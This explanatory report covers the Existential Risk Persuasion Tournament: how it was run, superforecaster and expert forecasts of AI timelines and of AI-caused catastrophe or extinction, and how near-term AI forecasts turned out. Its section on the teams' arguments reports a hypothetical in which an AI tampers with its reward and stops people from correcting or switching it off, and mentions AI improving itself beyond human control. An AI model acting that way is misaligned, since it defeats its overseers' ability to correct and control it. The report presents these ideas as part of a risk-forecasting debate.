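# Superforecasters and domain experts on AI in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

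## How the tournament was run and who took part

In a large forecasting tournament in 2022, the median specialist on artificial intelligence (AI) gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median generalist forecaster with a proven record gave 0.38%. The two groups argued for months and could earn money for persuading each other, but neither changed the other's views much.

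The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make forecasts and how to improve them, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants also estimated the danger from nuclear war, engineered and natural diseases, and climate change. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, gave the AI figures above in a podcast interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The groups' estimates differed most on AI, in percentage points, according to FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the July 2023 post that accompanied the full results.

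### Why FRI set forecasters beside specialists

In the summer of 2021, Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock applied for a grant to run the tournament. The philosopher Toby Ord had recently published *The Precipice*, which included a table of his personal probabilities for various threats to humanity, and many people were citing the table even though it gave only one person's guesses. After COVID-19 arrived, some people claimed to have predicted it. Karger and Tetlock looked for a systematic survey of what a large number of informed people thought about such dangers, but found only a quick conference poll, some think-tank reports and various personal estimates. The writers of these meant very different things by a "risk" from AI, from annoyance to human extinction. FRI therefore spent about six months writing definitions so that participants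 would be forecasting the same events.

Karger compared the tournament's aim to that of the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which since the 1960s has asked economists to forecast growth and unemployment. Legislators and officials already act on unspoken beliefs about how likely a disaster is. With a published set of probabilities, they can at least say where they disagree with it.

The term "superforecaster" comes from Tetlock's earlier work. He and the psychologist Barbara Mellers ran the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament organised by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the project recruited thousands of volunteers online, named the most accurate 2% each year "superforecasters", and put them on teams together for the following year. The volunteers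 were mostly men (83%) and mostly US citizens (74%), with an average age of forty. In the XPT, a superforecaster is a generalist with a similar record of accuracy, who need not have any special knowledge of AI.

IARPA's questions were mostly political and economic, such as who would win a foreign election, what gold would cost, or whether protests would break out in a given country. They covered events up to about two years ahead. Karger said that on some subjects the volunteers' forecasts were as accurate as those of experts, or perhaps more so. That is a good reason to include superforecasters in a tournament about the future, but forecasting an election a few months away is very different from forecasting the fate of humanity in 2100.

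There is a further difficulty, with small probabilities. The tournament scored its forecasters by the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question in its original form is

2(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Someone who gives 80% to an event that happens scores 0.08. Now take an event that does not happen: a forecast of 3% scores 0.0018 and a forecast of 0.38% scores about 0.00003. On a scale that runs to 2, the gap between these two scores is next to nothing, even though the first forecast is nearly eight times the second. Only a long run of comparable questions could separate the two forecasters, since 3% implies about three events in a hundred and 0.38% implies fewer than one. Karger acknowledged that most of the research on good forecasting concerns questions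 whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%, and that nobody yet knows the right way to draw out forecasts of very unlikely events.

Specialists knew the subject, or at least worked in it, but FRI had no comparable record of their accuracy. Karger left open both explanations of the gap, that superforecasters may know too little about AI and that people who study a danger for a living may overrate it. Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good early indicators of long-run outcomes are hard to find. The XPT was partly an attempt to build a tournament that could cope with those conditions.

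### The four stages

Everyone had to answer the questions about extinction and mass death for the years 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each person also received a random selection from 45 other questions, most about nearer events, such as how much a developer would spend on the largest single AI training experiment. Some people answered all 45. Clancy, an economist then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, counts 59 questions in all in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024). He used the tournament's figures on disease and described its procedure in the same order as Karger.

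Participants began alone. Each submitted probabilities and written reasons before seeing anyone else's, which gave FRI a record of what people believed on arrival.

FRI then put superforecasters and experts in separate online teams, where members could revise their forecasts after discussion. The expert teams mixed disciplines, so an AI researcher might spend this stage with specialists in nuclear weapons or climate.

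In the third stage, FRI merged each superforecaster team with an expert team. This was the main test of persuasion, because participants now had to answer arguments from the other group. They then submitted individual forecasts again. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and discussions, and its members could update their own forecasts once more. This gave them a chance to notice if their team had reached an odd conclusion or missed a good argument.

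Teams also recorded their arguments in "wikis". According to a post Williams wrote with FRI on the tournament's more general questions, each wiki gave the strongest case for the team's median forecast, the reasons for plausible higher and lower forecasts, and the main points of disagreement. Participants wrote more than five million words in total. FRI's staff had to condense them, and Karger warned that any account of the arguments therefore depends on how the staff understood what people meant.

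The staged design lets researchers compare a person's forecasts before and after contact with the other group, but only on the questions about extinction and catastrophe. On the other 45 questions, too few people gave both an early and a late forecast, which Karger called a flaw of the project, and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) reported only the final numbers. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, according to FRI's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later, so the forecasts don't reflect participants' reactions to it.

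### What participants were paid for

A tournament usually pays for accuracy once the outcome is known, and FRI planned to do this where it could. Clancy reports that FRI promised prizes for accurate forecasts on questions about 2024 and 2030, to be paid after those dates.

FRI could not base prizes on the accuracy of forecasts about 2100, because most participants will be dead by then, and if humanity is extinct nobody will be left to pay or be paid. For these distant questions it used reciprocal scoring, which pays people for predicting the forecasts of other skilled participants. It also paid bonuses to people who combined accurate predictions of those forecasts with persuasive written reasons. FRI hoped that people who reason well and understand what other careful people think would also forecast the far future more reliably, and it presented this as something the tournament was testing.

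Nobody stood to earn anything directly for being right on the question where the groups disagreed most. Even so, participants put in far more work than survey respondents do. Clancy says they typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. He treats its forecasts as the best available on biological disasters, while noting how far apart the two groups were.

### Who counted as an expert

FRI contacted university departments, research laboratories in universities and companies, and organisations that work on existential risk. It also advertised through blogs and Twitter. Several hundred people expressed interest. Two independent analysts sorted the applicants by their publications and work history, and where they disagreed, a third decided after discussion. FRI then offered places to those with the most expertise.

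Its posts do not agree on how many people ended up in each group. The introduction to the series of results gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, and the post with Williams gives 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The full report, *Forecasting Existential Risks*, settles the point in favour of the second count. It puts the expert sample at 80 and breaks it down as follows:

| Group | Participants |
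|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 89 |
| AI experts | 32 |
| General existential-risk researchers | 15 |
| Biological-risk experts | 12 |
| Nuclear experts | 12 |
| Climate experts | 9 |
| Total | 169 |

The "expert" forecast on AI extinction comes from at most 32 people. On AI questions, FRI treats the other 48 experts as non-domain experts and reports their forecasts separately.

The experts included well-published researchers from leading AI laboratories, graduate students in synthetic biology, and generalists at think tanks. In a survey of the participants, 44% of the experts said they had spent more than 200 hours (about five weeks of full-time work) in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. Many of the other experts presumably spent less time on these causes because their expertise was in the technology or policy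 field rather than in existential risk itself.

FRI ran a separate survey of the public alongside the tournament. The respondents were college graduates, mostly from Britain and the United States, who answered some of the questions but did not take part in the debates.

### What "catastrophe" and "extinction" meant

The tournament's questions define a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. With a world population of about eight billion, that is some 800 million deaths. Such an event may never have happened. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about 20% of humanity, but over decades.

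The AI question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or reduce the world's population below 5,000. A disaster that killed 99.9% of humanity would still leave about eight million survivors, so it would count as a catastrophe but not as extinction. A participant who thought AI very dangerous could therefore reasonably give a low probability, reasoning that somebody on a remote island would probably survive almost anything.

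Neither definition covers everything that writers on the subject mean by existential risk. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which would include a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs to machines or to a tyranny. The XPT's two headline questions covered only deaths, so a forecaster who mainly feared a loss of control without mass deaths could not record that fear in answering them.

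The median forecasts for human extinction from any cause by 2100 were 6% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters. These are easy to confuse with the medians for extinction caused by AI, which were 3% and 0.38%. Karger himself cited the totals as the AI figures at one point in his interview.

### What a group median hides

FRI mostly reports medians, which suit this kind of data because a single extreme answer hardly affects them. The median is the middle answer when a group's answers are listed from lowest to highest. For 89 superforecasters it is the 45th answer, and for 32 AI experts it is the point halfway between the 16th and 17th.

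A median does not show how much a group disagrees. Suppose five people put the chance of some disaster at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.4%, 5% and 40%. Their median is 0.4%, the same as if all five had said 0.4%. Their average is about 9%, more than twenty times the median, mostly because one person said 40%. "Superforecasters think the risk is 0.38%" is therefore shorthand for saying that half of them gave that number or less and half gave that number or more.

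In the discussion under FRI's announcement, one reader remarked on how narrow the intervals around FRI's medians were. For total extinction risk by 2100, the upper end of the superforecasters' 95% interval was only about twice the lower end. The reply was that the interval concerns what the median member of the group would forecast and does not reflect each forecaster's own uncertainty. Such an interval shrinks roughly with the square root of the group's size, so recruiting four times as many people would roughly halve it even if their opinions were just as scattered.

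Individual uncertainty could be enormous. FRI asked participants what year humanity would go extinct, and Williams reports a superforecaster median of the year 15,000, with a 90% interval from 2250 to 1,640,000.

### What kinds of evidence bear on the gap

The medians show that the groups disagreed when FRI asked them in 2022. The AI questions for 2100 will not resolve for most of a century, so any judgement about which group was right has to use less direct evidence.

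By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall. This is much weaker evidence about their forecasts for 2100, because nobody knows how far accuracy over two or three years carries over to eighty. The questions that resolve in 2030 may help a little. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, FRI says that it will use them to check whether people who forecast well five to eight years out hold different views about existential risk.

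Participants predicted one another's forecasts, which can show whether they understood the other side. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal article on the tournament, reports that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts of that risk would be. This error is measurable, but it concerns other people's opinions, and someone who makes it can still be right about AI.

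After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran an adversarial collaboration, in which 22 people, some worried about AI and some sceptical, worked together to find out why they disagreed. This method can show whether a misunderstanding explains the disagreement, or whether some event in the next few years would resolve it. FRI chose these people because they disagreed, so their forecasts do not represent those of experts or superforecasters in general.

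The experts were more likely than the superforecasters to have attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on existential risk. They were also more likely to drop out of the tournament. These differences can make it plausible that a different set of experts would have given a different median, but they aren't enough to establish how different it would have been or whether the participants were mistaken.

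Other panels offer a partial check on that. If forecasters and specialists recruited in another way show a similar gap, the XPT's particular mix of people is less likely to explain it. FRI itself has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since 2025, repeatedly surveying experts, superforecasters and the public. The comparison is always imperfect, though, because later panels answer different questions, after several more years of progress in AI.

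## What superforecasters and experts predicted about AI

FRI asked when very capable AI might exist, as well as about the deaths it might cause, because how dangerous AI looks depends partly on how soon it might arrive. Someone who expects no such system before 2100 has little reason to fear that it will kill everyone by then. The superforecasters expected powerful AI later than the AI experts did, which could partly explain why they also thought it less dangerous.

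### When advanced AI would arrive

FRI asked in what year "advanced AI" would exist, meaning a single system that could do four things. It had to pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges exchange messages with the system and try to expose it as a machine. It also had to answer questions well across many fields, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from 100 hours of play or less.

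A separate question concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. There is no agreed test for it. FRI asked how likely it was that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm by 2030, 2050 or 2100 that AGI exists. Rose Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, which she wrote with FRI, gives the median answers:

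| Group | Advanced AI: number answering | Advanced AI: median year (90% interval) | Bostrom affirms AGI: number answering | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 32–34 | 2060 (2035–2120) | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| AI experts | 9 | 2046 (2029–2100) | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |
| All experts | 23–24 | 2046 (2029–2097) | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |

The interval beside each year runs from the date by which the typical forecaster saw a 5% chance of advanced AI to the date by which they saw a 95% chance. Each group's interval easily contains the other group's median, so a typical superforecaster thought advanced AI could plausibly arrive in 2046, and a typical AI expert thought it might not arrive until 2060 or well beyond.

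On Bostrom's verdict, the groups differed most in relative terms about 2030, with superforecasters giving a 1% chance by then and AI experts 9%. Both groups thought it likely by 2100. A straight line between the 2050 and 2100 medians crosses 50% at about 2077 for the superforecasters and 2055 for the AI experts. This rough calculation suggests a gap of about twenty years on this question, compared with fourteen on advanced AI.

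The experts as a whole gave almost the same answers as the AI experts for every date except 2030. Many of the experts worked on nuclear weapons, disease or climate, so specialist knowledge of AI can't be the only reason the experts expected AGI earlier than the superforecasters did. For 2030, the median for all experts (3%) is closer to the superforecasters' median than to the AI experts'. But only five AI experts answered, so their median is one person's answer, the third-highest.

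Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, expected AI to advance faster than the tournament's participants did. When the tournament closed, the Metaculus median was 2028 for a weak version of AGI and 2040 for a strong one. Hadshar judges FRI's criteria for advanced AI to be harder to meet than the weak version and easier than the strong one. Even the tournament's AI experts, at 2046, therefore gave a later date for FRI's criteria than Metaculus users gave for the more difficult strong version. Surveys of machine-learning researchers from 2017 to 2019 had produced medians between 2060 and 2068, but those were for machines that outperform people at every task, a far higher standard than FRI's four tests.

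### Why teams expected early or late dates

As evidence for early dates, teams cited recent advances in AI, including language models such as GPT-3, image generators such as DALL-E 2, and progress in speech recognition, planning and robot control. One team noted that researchers had often set supposedly impossible tasks and then completed them within a decade or two. Some members also accepted the "scaling hypothesis" that bigger models, more data and more computing power will produce AGI without further theoretical breakthroughs.

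Others gave weight to people who had studied the subject longer. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy had estimated AI timelines by comparing the computing power needed for training with various biological quantities, and she had just shortened her own timelines. The Metaculus median date for weak AGI had moved six years earlier during 2022. One team argued that it was wise to defer to such forecasts unless there were strong reasons not to.

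Sceptics replied that this put too much weight on two good years. People had been predicting thinking machines for about 75 years, and most had expected them too early. Several teams named the inventor Ray Kurzweil as a forecaster whose predicted dates had already passed. Earlier machine learning methods had also advanced quickly before reaching their limits. One team pointed out that the first half of an S-shaped curve looks just like exponential growth, so nobody can tell from early progress where the curve will flatten.

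Much of the technical disagreement was about generality. A system might do very well on each of FRI's four tests separately, but combining those abilities in one system could be much harder, especially since most human behaviour has never been digitised and so cannot be used as training data. Those who argued for early dates cited Gato, a single DeepMind network that could play Atari games, caption images and control a robot arm. Those who argued for later dates compared AI with driverless cars, where engineers did the first 90% of the job with perhaps 10% of the effort and then slowed down.

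Teams also considered what might slow or speed up research. War could stop it, or speed it up by setting off an arms race. Governments might legislate against AI if the public grew frightened, and a recession might cut budgets. At least one team put "never" at the late end of its range because it saw more than a 5% chance that humanity would die out first. One team suggested that we may live in a simulation whose operators would not let us build AGI.

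Some of the caution came more from how the questions would be resolved than from doubts about AI's capabilities. One team pointed out that developers were unlikely to aim for exactly these four skills, and that showing a very advanced system could win at *Montezuma's Revenge* might not be a priority for anyone. A forecaster could expect very powerful AI in 2045 and still give a later date for "advanced AI" because the tests might come late. The Bostrom question had a similar weakness, since it depended on what would convince Bostrom.

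The wikis contain a far wider range of views than the medians suggest. One team's notes include an argument for a 55% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and a 100% chance by 2050, with a non-AI catastrophe as the most likely obstacle. Another team's notes include an argument for almost 0% by 2030 and 15–40% by 2050.

### Forecasts of catastrophe and extinction

Many more people answered the compulsory questions about risk. In a companion post on those answers, Hadshar reports the following medians:

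| Event caused by AI | Group | Number answering | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (over 10% of humans die within five years) | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 humans left) | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

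For extinction by 2030, the superforecasters' median is one in a million and the AI experts' is one in 5,000, a 200-fold difference. By 2100 the difference is only about eightfold, but the gap in percentage points has grown from almost nothing to 2.6. The ratio is more useful for comparing how worried the two groups are about the next few years, while the percentage-point gap probably matters more for deciding how much society should spend by 2100. In percentage points, the groups disagree most about catastrophe, by about ten points.

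Both groups' figures differed from other published estimates. Metaculus users gave a 4% chance that an AI failure would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100, which is closer to the superforecasters' answer than to the experts'. Ord had put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10% over roughly the next century, more than three times the AI experts' figure for extinction, although his definition covers more than extinction.

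The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but they thought AI was more likely to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%). Hadshar describes AI as "roughly an order of magnitude" more likely than nuclear weapons to cause extinction by 2050 and 2100, but by her own figures it is about three times as likely by 2050 and five times as likely by 2100.

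The superforecasters estimated that AI was the largest single source of extinction risk, which helps explain their funding priorities. In surveys before and after the tournament, FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, and the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to reduce various existential risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share every time. FRI also asked how they would allocate $50 billion if nobody were yet spending anything on these risks. Both groups again gave AI the most, except in the closing survey, where the superforecasters gave more to nuclear risk. Hadshar suggests that they thought nuclear risk deserved more money in total, but that AI was underfunded given what others were already spending.

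### What the teams argued about the danger

Most of the arguments for a low extinction forecast were about the logistical difficulty of killing nearly everyone. One team noted that two million people live in the Sahara and that about ten thousand belong to tribes with no need of the outside world. Another team argued that a hostile AI would have human rivals, but that it would gain nothing by hunting down villagers in remote Papua New Guinea, who would threaten it no more than raccoons would.

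The reply was that an AI system might kill people without hunting anybody. A system with the goal of preventing metal from corroding might remove oxygen from the atmosphere, which would kill everyone, including people in remote places. A team gave another example in which AI cools the planet because computers run better at low temperatures. If such side effects are possible, remoteness offers little protection, and the raccoon argument applies only to an AI that kills selectively.

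Teams also disagreed about whether AI would have any reason to do harm. Some members saw no reason to expect ill intent, and one team asked why a superhuman system would compete for the Earth's resources when there are far more in space. On the opposing view, AI could do harm without ill intent. Developers train some systems by giving them a numerical reward, and one team's AI expert argued that a capable system would often find it easier to tamper with the reward than to earn it. People who noticed would want to change the system or switch it off. A system that could foresee this would have a reason to stop them first, and the expert thought the result would probably be catastrophic.

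The worried side thought AI could cause destruction through engineered diseases, nuclear war started through military use of AI, attacks on supply chains, and technologies that nobody has yet thought of. They also thought AI might improve itself repeatedly until people could no longer follow or control what it was doing. One team responded that intelligence is different from knowledge, and that even a brilliant designer would need many laboratory experiments to make a new pathogen, and perhaps help from its intended victims. Others expected armed forces to resist an AI that tried to seize mines and chip factories, and thought AI might speed up the development of vaccines as well as weapons.

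Finally, the teams disagreed about how people would respond to AI's risks. Optimists expected companies and governments to keep AI away from critical systems because the danger would be obvious, and expected AI safety research to keep growing. Pessimists thought the efficiency gains would tempt people to use AI in those systems anyway. They also doubted that safety research would keep pace with AI, or that developers would get many attempts to correct a mistake if progress came suddenly.

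The argument about remote survivors probably explains little of the gap between the groups for 2100. The superforecasters' median for extinction was 18% of their median for catastrophe, and the AI experts' was 25%. Dividing medians gives only a rough estimate, but the figures suggest that both groups thought most AI catastrophes would leave survivors, and that they roughly agreed on the share. They already differed almost sixfold on the probability that AI would kill a tenth of humanity, which could happen without anyone in remote places dying.

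### How much of the gap later dates can explain

In the survey that closed the tournament, FRI asked participants for the chance of human extinction if powerful AI arrived by 2070. The survey defined powerful AI in two ways. AGI meant cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transformed the world to a comparable degree. Transformative AI (TAI) meant any scenario in which world output in a year exceeds 115% of the highest output of any earlier year. Hadshar compares the answers with the same people's unconditional tournament forecasts, so the unconditional figures differ slightly from those for the full groups.

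| Forecast | Superforecasters (78) | AI experts (23) |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100, no assumption about dates | 0.225% | 2% (21 people) |
| Extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| Extinction by 2100 if TAI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| Extinction by 2200 if TAI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 5% |

The superforecasters' estimate for 2100 clearly depended on when they expected AI to arrive, since it more than quadrupled when they assumed either kind of AI. But the AI experts' estimate tripled when they assumed AGI, so the ratio between the two groups' estimates fell only from about nine to six.

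A short calculation shows how little the difference in dates contributes. A forecaster's overall risk should equal

P(AGI) × P(extinction if AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(extinction if no AGI).

The superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a probability of 13% and put the risk at 1% if it arrives by then, so that scenario contributes 0.13 percentage points to their total risk of 0.225%. The remaining 0.095 points imply a risk of about 0.11% if AGI does not arrive by 2070. Replacing the superforecasters' 13% with the AI experts' 20%, and changing nothing else, would raise their total to about 0.29%, still far below the experts' 2%. Most of the gap must therefore come from disagreement about what happens after AGI arrives, or about AI that falls short of it.

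This calculation treats the medians as if they all came from one person, and it ignores when AGI arrives within the period. An expert who expects AGI in 2040 allows sixty years for things to go wrong before 2100, while a superforecaster who expects it in 2069 allows about thirty. The forecasts for 2200 offer some support for this explanation. Assuming AGI by 2070, extending the deadline to 2200 triples the superforecasters' median to 3% but hardly changes the experts', so the ratio falls to a little over two. The groups are still four percentage points apart, though, which is a wider gap than in the forecasts that assumed no date for AGI.

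The surveys also worded the question differently. In the tournament, FRI asked about extinction caused by AI, but in the closing survey it asked about "human extinction" without naming a cause. Some respondents may have included nuclear war and disease, especially for 2200, which allows another century for such dangers. The superforecasters' 1% for extinction with AGI is the same as their tournament median for extinction from any cause. So the fourfold rise may overstate how much AGI alone worried them, and their slower-acting dangers may not all come from AI.

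### How firm the numbers are

The closing survey also provides a check on the tournament's date forecasts. FRI ran it from November 2022 to February 2023, and 78 superforecasters and 23 AI experts responded, far more than had answered the date questions in the tournament. Superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 13%, and AI experts put it at 20%. The tournament figures for Bostrom affirming by 2050 that AGI exists were 20.5% and 46%. The survey's definition of AGI was more demanding, so its numbers should be lower, but the difference between the groups also shrank from about 25 percentage points to seven.

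In both the tournament and the survey, FRI asked nearly the same question about the probability that world output would at some point before 2100 exceed its previous annual record by more than 15%. The AI experts' median was 25% in the tournament, where five of them answered, and 5% in the survey, where 23 did. The superforecasters' median barely changed, from 2.75% to 3%. The AI experts' median was therefore about nine times the superforecasters' in the tournament, but only two percentage points higher in the survey.

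It isn't clear which figure is more reliable. The survey had a larger sample, but FRI didn't pay participants for good answers, and they didn't discuss their answers. ChatGPT also came out while the survey was open, though this would probably have raised the experts' forecasts of rapid growth. The most likely explanation for the fall is that five people are too small a sample. If one or two of them changed their minds, the spread of their answers could also grow considerably. Over the tournament, the standard deviation of the AI experts' forecasts about Bostrom roughly tripled, while that of the superforecasters fell by 42%.

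Some answers contradicted each other outright. The survey defined TAI as growth of more than 15% in a year, so TAI by 2070 cannot be more likely than such growth by 2100. Yet every group's medians had it the wrong way round:

| Group | TAI by 2070 | Growth above 15% by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.75% | 3% |
| AI experts | 15% | 5% |
| All experts | 16% | 10% |

Taking medians does not explain these contradictions. If the same people answered both questions and each gave the later date at least as high a probability, the group's median for the later date could not be lower, so at least one person in each group must have been inconsistent. Perhaps respondents imagined a vivid story when they read "transformative AI" but not when they read "growth of more than 15%". Respondents were also more willing to agree with a statement than to give it a high probability. About 38% of superforecasters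 agreed that AGI would arise within fifty years, but only 26% gave it at least a 50% chance by 2070. Among all experts, the shares were 61% and 36%.

Indirect methods produced earlier dates still. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that putting the superforecasters' forecasts of computing costs and spending into Cotra's model gave about a 35% chance by 2070 that developers could afford enough computing power to train TAI. The superforecasters' direct answer for TAI was 3.75%. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* did the same with a model by the research group Epoch and got median dates for TAI of 2065 with the superforecasters' inputs and 2052 with the experts'. This doesn't show that the participants secretly expected TAI earlier, because both models define it differently from the survey and contain assumptions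 that the forecasters never made. But someone who accepts such a model and is reassured by the superforecasters' low direct figure has to explain why the superforecasters' own inputs imply a higher probability.

The answers on risk came from larger groups, but individual estimates varied widely. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, a staff member reported that superforecasters' initial estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2030 ranged from exactly zero to 21.9%. A reader called zero a bad sign, since nobody can be infinitely confident that humanity will survive. The zeros suggest that some participants had not thought hard about very small probabilities.

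### Odds and percentages

FRI's separate survey of the public shows how much estimates of small probabilities can depend on the form of the question. The 912 college graduates surveyed answered in percentages, giving a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, FRI asked members of the same sample to complete the phrase "1 in X" instead, after showing them ten examples that ranged from a coin landing tails (1 in 2) to a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, both drops of nearly six orders of magnitude.

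The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had changed the format and the examples at the same time, and readers of its announcement disagreed about which mattered more. One thought that people associate odds with lotteries and percentages with elections, so "1 in X" leads them to give tiny numbers even without examples. Another thought the examples mattered more and proposed an experiment to separate the two effects. One group would see the rare events as percentages, and another would see odds for more ordinary events, such as the 1-in-100 lifetime risk of dying in a car accident.

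The more important dispute was whether the tournament's own forecasts had the same weakness. An FRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team but had probably influenced participants less than the public, because most experts already had views about these risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The first reader accepted this but asked how much less. In the reader's hypothetical example, switching to odds might lower the superforecasters' estimates a thousandfold and the experts' ten-thousandfold, which would still be far less than the change in the public's estimates. The median forecasts for AI extinction by 2100 would then be about 1 in 260,000 for superforecasters and 1 in 330,000 for experts, and the gap between the groups would nearly disappear.

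The 2030 forecasts are some evidence against such a large effect among superforecasters. Their median was 0.0001%, or one in a million, so answering in percentages did not stop them from giving very small numbers when they thought those were right. The effect on AI experts is harder to judge. FRI had given participants seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%, and an expert unsure whether to write 0.1% or 5% could easily have stayed near the familiar figure. Finding out how many did would require asking similar experts in both formats.

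## How the short-range AI forecasts turned out

On the AI questions that had resolved by mid-2025, both superforecasters and AI experts had expected too little progress, and the superforecasters had expected less than the experts. The experts' lead on these questions is weak evidence that they are also closer to the truth about extinction, because they had no such lead across all 38 resolved questions, and the more accurate forecasters held no distinctive views about long-run risk.

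### How FRI compared the groups

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published the comparison in September 2025. FRI counts 172 questions in the tournament and Clancy counts 59, presumably because participants answered many questions for several dates and FRI counts each date separately. The 38 questions with known outcomes covered biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture, and progress in AI.

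On each question, FRI compared the superforecasters with the experts in that subject. It also scored the sample of college graduates who had answered some of the questions outside the tournament, and two simple rules, one that forecasts no change and one that extends the current trend.

FRI reports the results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary around their average, to put different kinds of error on a common scale. Missing the price of hydrogen by a dollar, for example, is hard to compare directly with giving a 10% chance to something that then happens. If scores follow a bell curve, someone one standard deviation better than the median participant is more accurate than about 84% of the others. The public sample scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put a typical member of the public at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

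### Four results on AI

The biggest surprises about AI came from three benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI systems) and a mathematics contest. The table gives the probability each group assigned to each actual outcome, and the ratio of the experts' probability to the superforecasters'.

| Test | What it measures | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Solving problems from school mathematics competitions | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
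| MMLU | Answering multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law, medicine and physics | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | Answering multiple-choice questions about long passages of text | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | Reaching gold-medal standard, by 2025, in the leading contest for school students | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

On average, the superforecasters had given the four outcomes a probability of 9.7% and the experts 24.6%. For the benchmarks, these percentages probably mean the chance each group gave to AI systems scoring at least as high as they actually did. In the Olympiad, AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

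The experts did better, but they did not do well. They thought every one of these outcomes less likely than not. Treating each as a yes-or-no event and applying the Brier formula, on which lower scores are better, gives the experts an average of about 1.17 and the superforecasters about 1.64. Someone who knew nothing and answered 50% each time would have scored 0.5. (This calculation isn't FRI's, and it covers only four questions.)

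All four outcomes also exceeded expectations. When that happens, the people who gave higher forecasts will look better informed, whether they had good reasons or were just more excitable.

### How much the four results favour the experts

A likelihood ratio is one way to measure this evidence. It compares how strongly two rival views predicted what happened:

odds after = odds before × P(outcome if the experts' view is right) / P(outcome if the superforecasters' view is right).

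The ratio for MATH is 21.4 divided by 9.3, or 2.3, so that result alone should make a reader's odds on the experts' view 2.3 times as high. If the four outcomes were independent, the ratios would multiply:

2.30 × 3.47 × 2.16 × 3.74 ≈ 65.

A reader who began with no preference between the two views would then be 98.5% confident in the experts'.

But the outcomes are not independent. The same kind of language model, trained with similar methods and funded by the same surge of investment, did well on all of them. If a superforecaster had learned in 2022 that models would soon do extremely well on MATH, she would surely have raised her forecast for MMLU too. Once the MATH result is known, the MMLU result is much less surprising and adds much less evidence about which group forecasts better.

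In the extreme case, AI could reach Olympiad gold by 2025 only if progress were also fast enough to produce the three high benchmark scores. The probability of all four outcomes would then equal the probability of the gold medal, which the experts put at 8.6% and the superforecasters at 2.3%. The combined ratio of the experts' probability to the superforecasters' would fall from 65 to 3.7. The geometric mean of the four individual ratios is about 2.8.

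The outcomes were probably partly linked, so a cautious reader could count them as a single result with a likelihood ratio between 2 and 4 in the experts' favor. A reader with no initial preference would then be 67% to 80% confident in the experts' view. A reader who had thought the superforecasters three times as likely to be right would end up roughly undecided.

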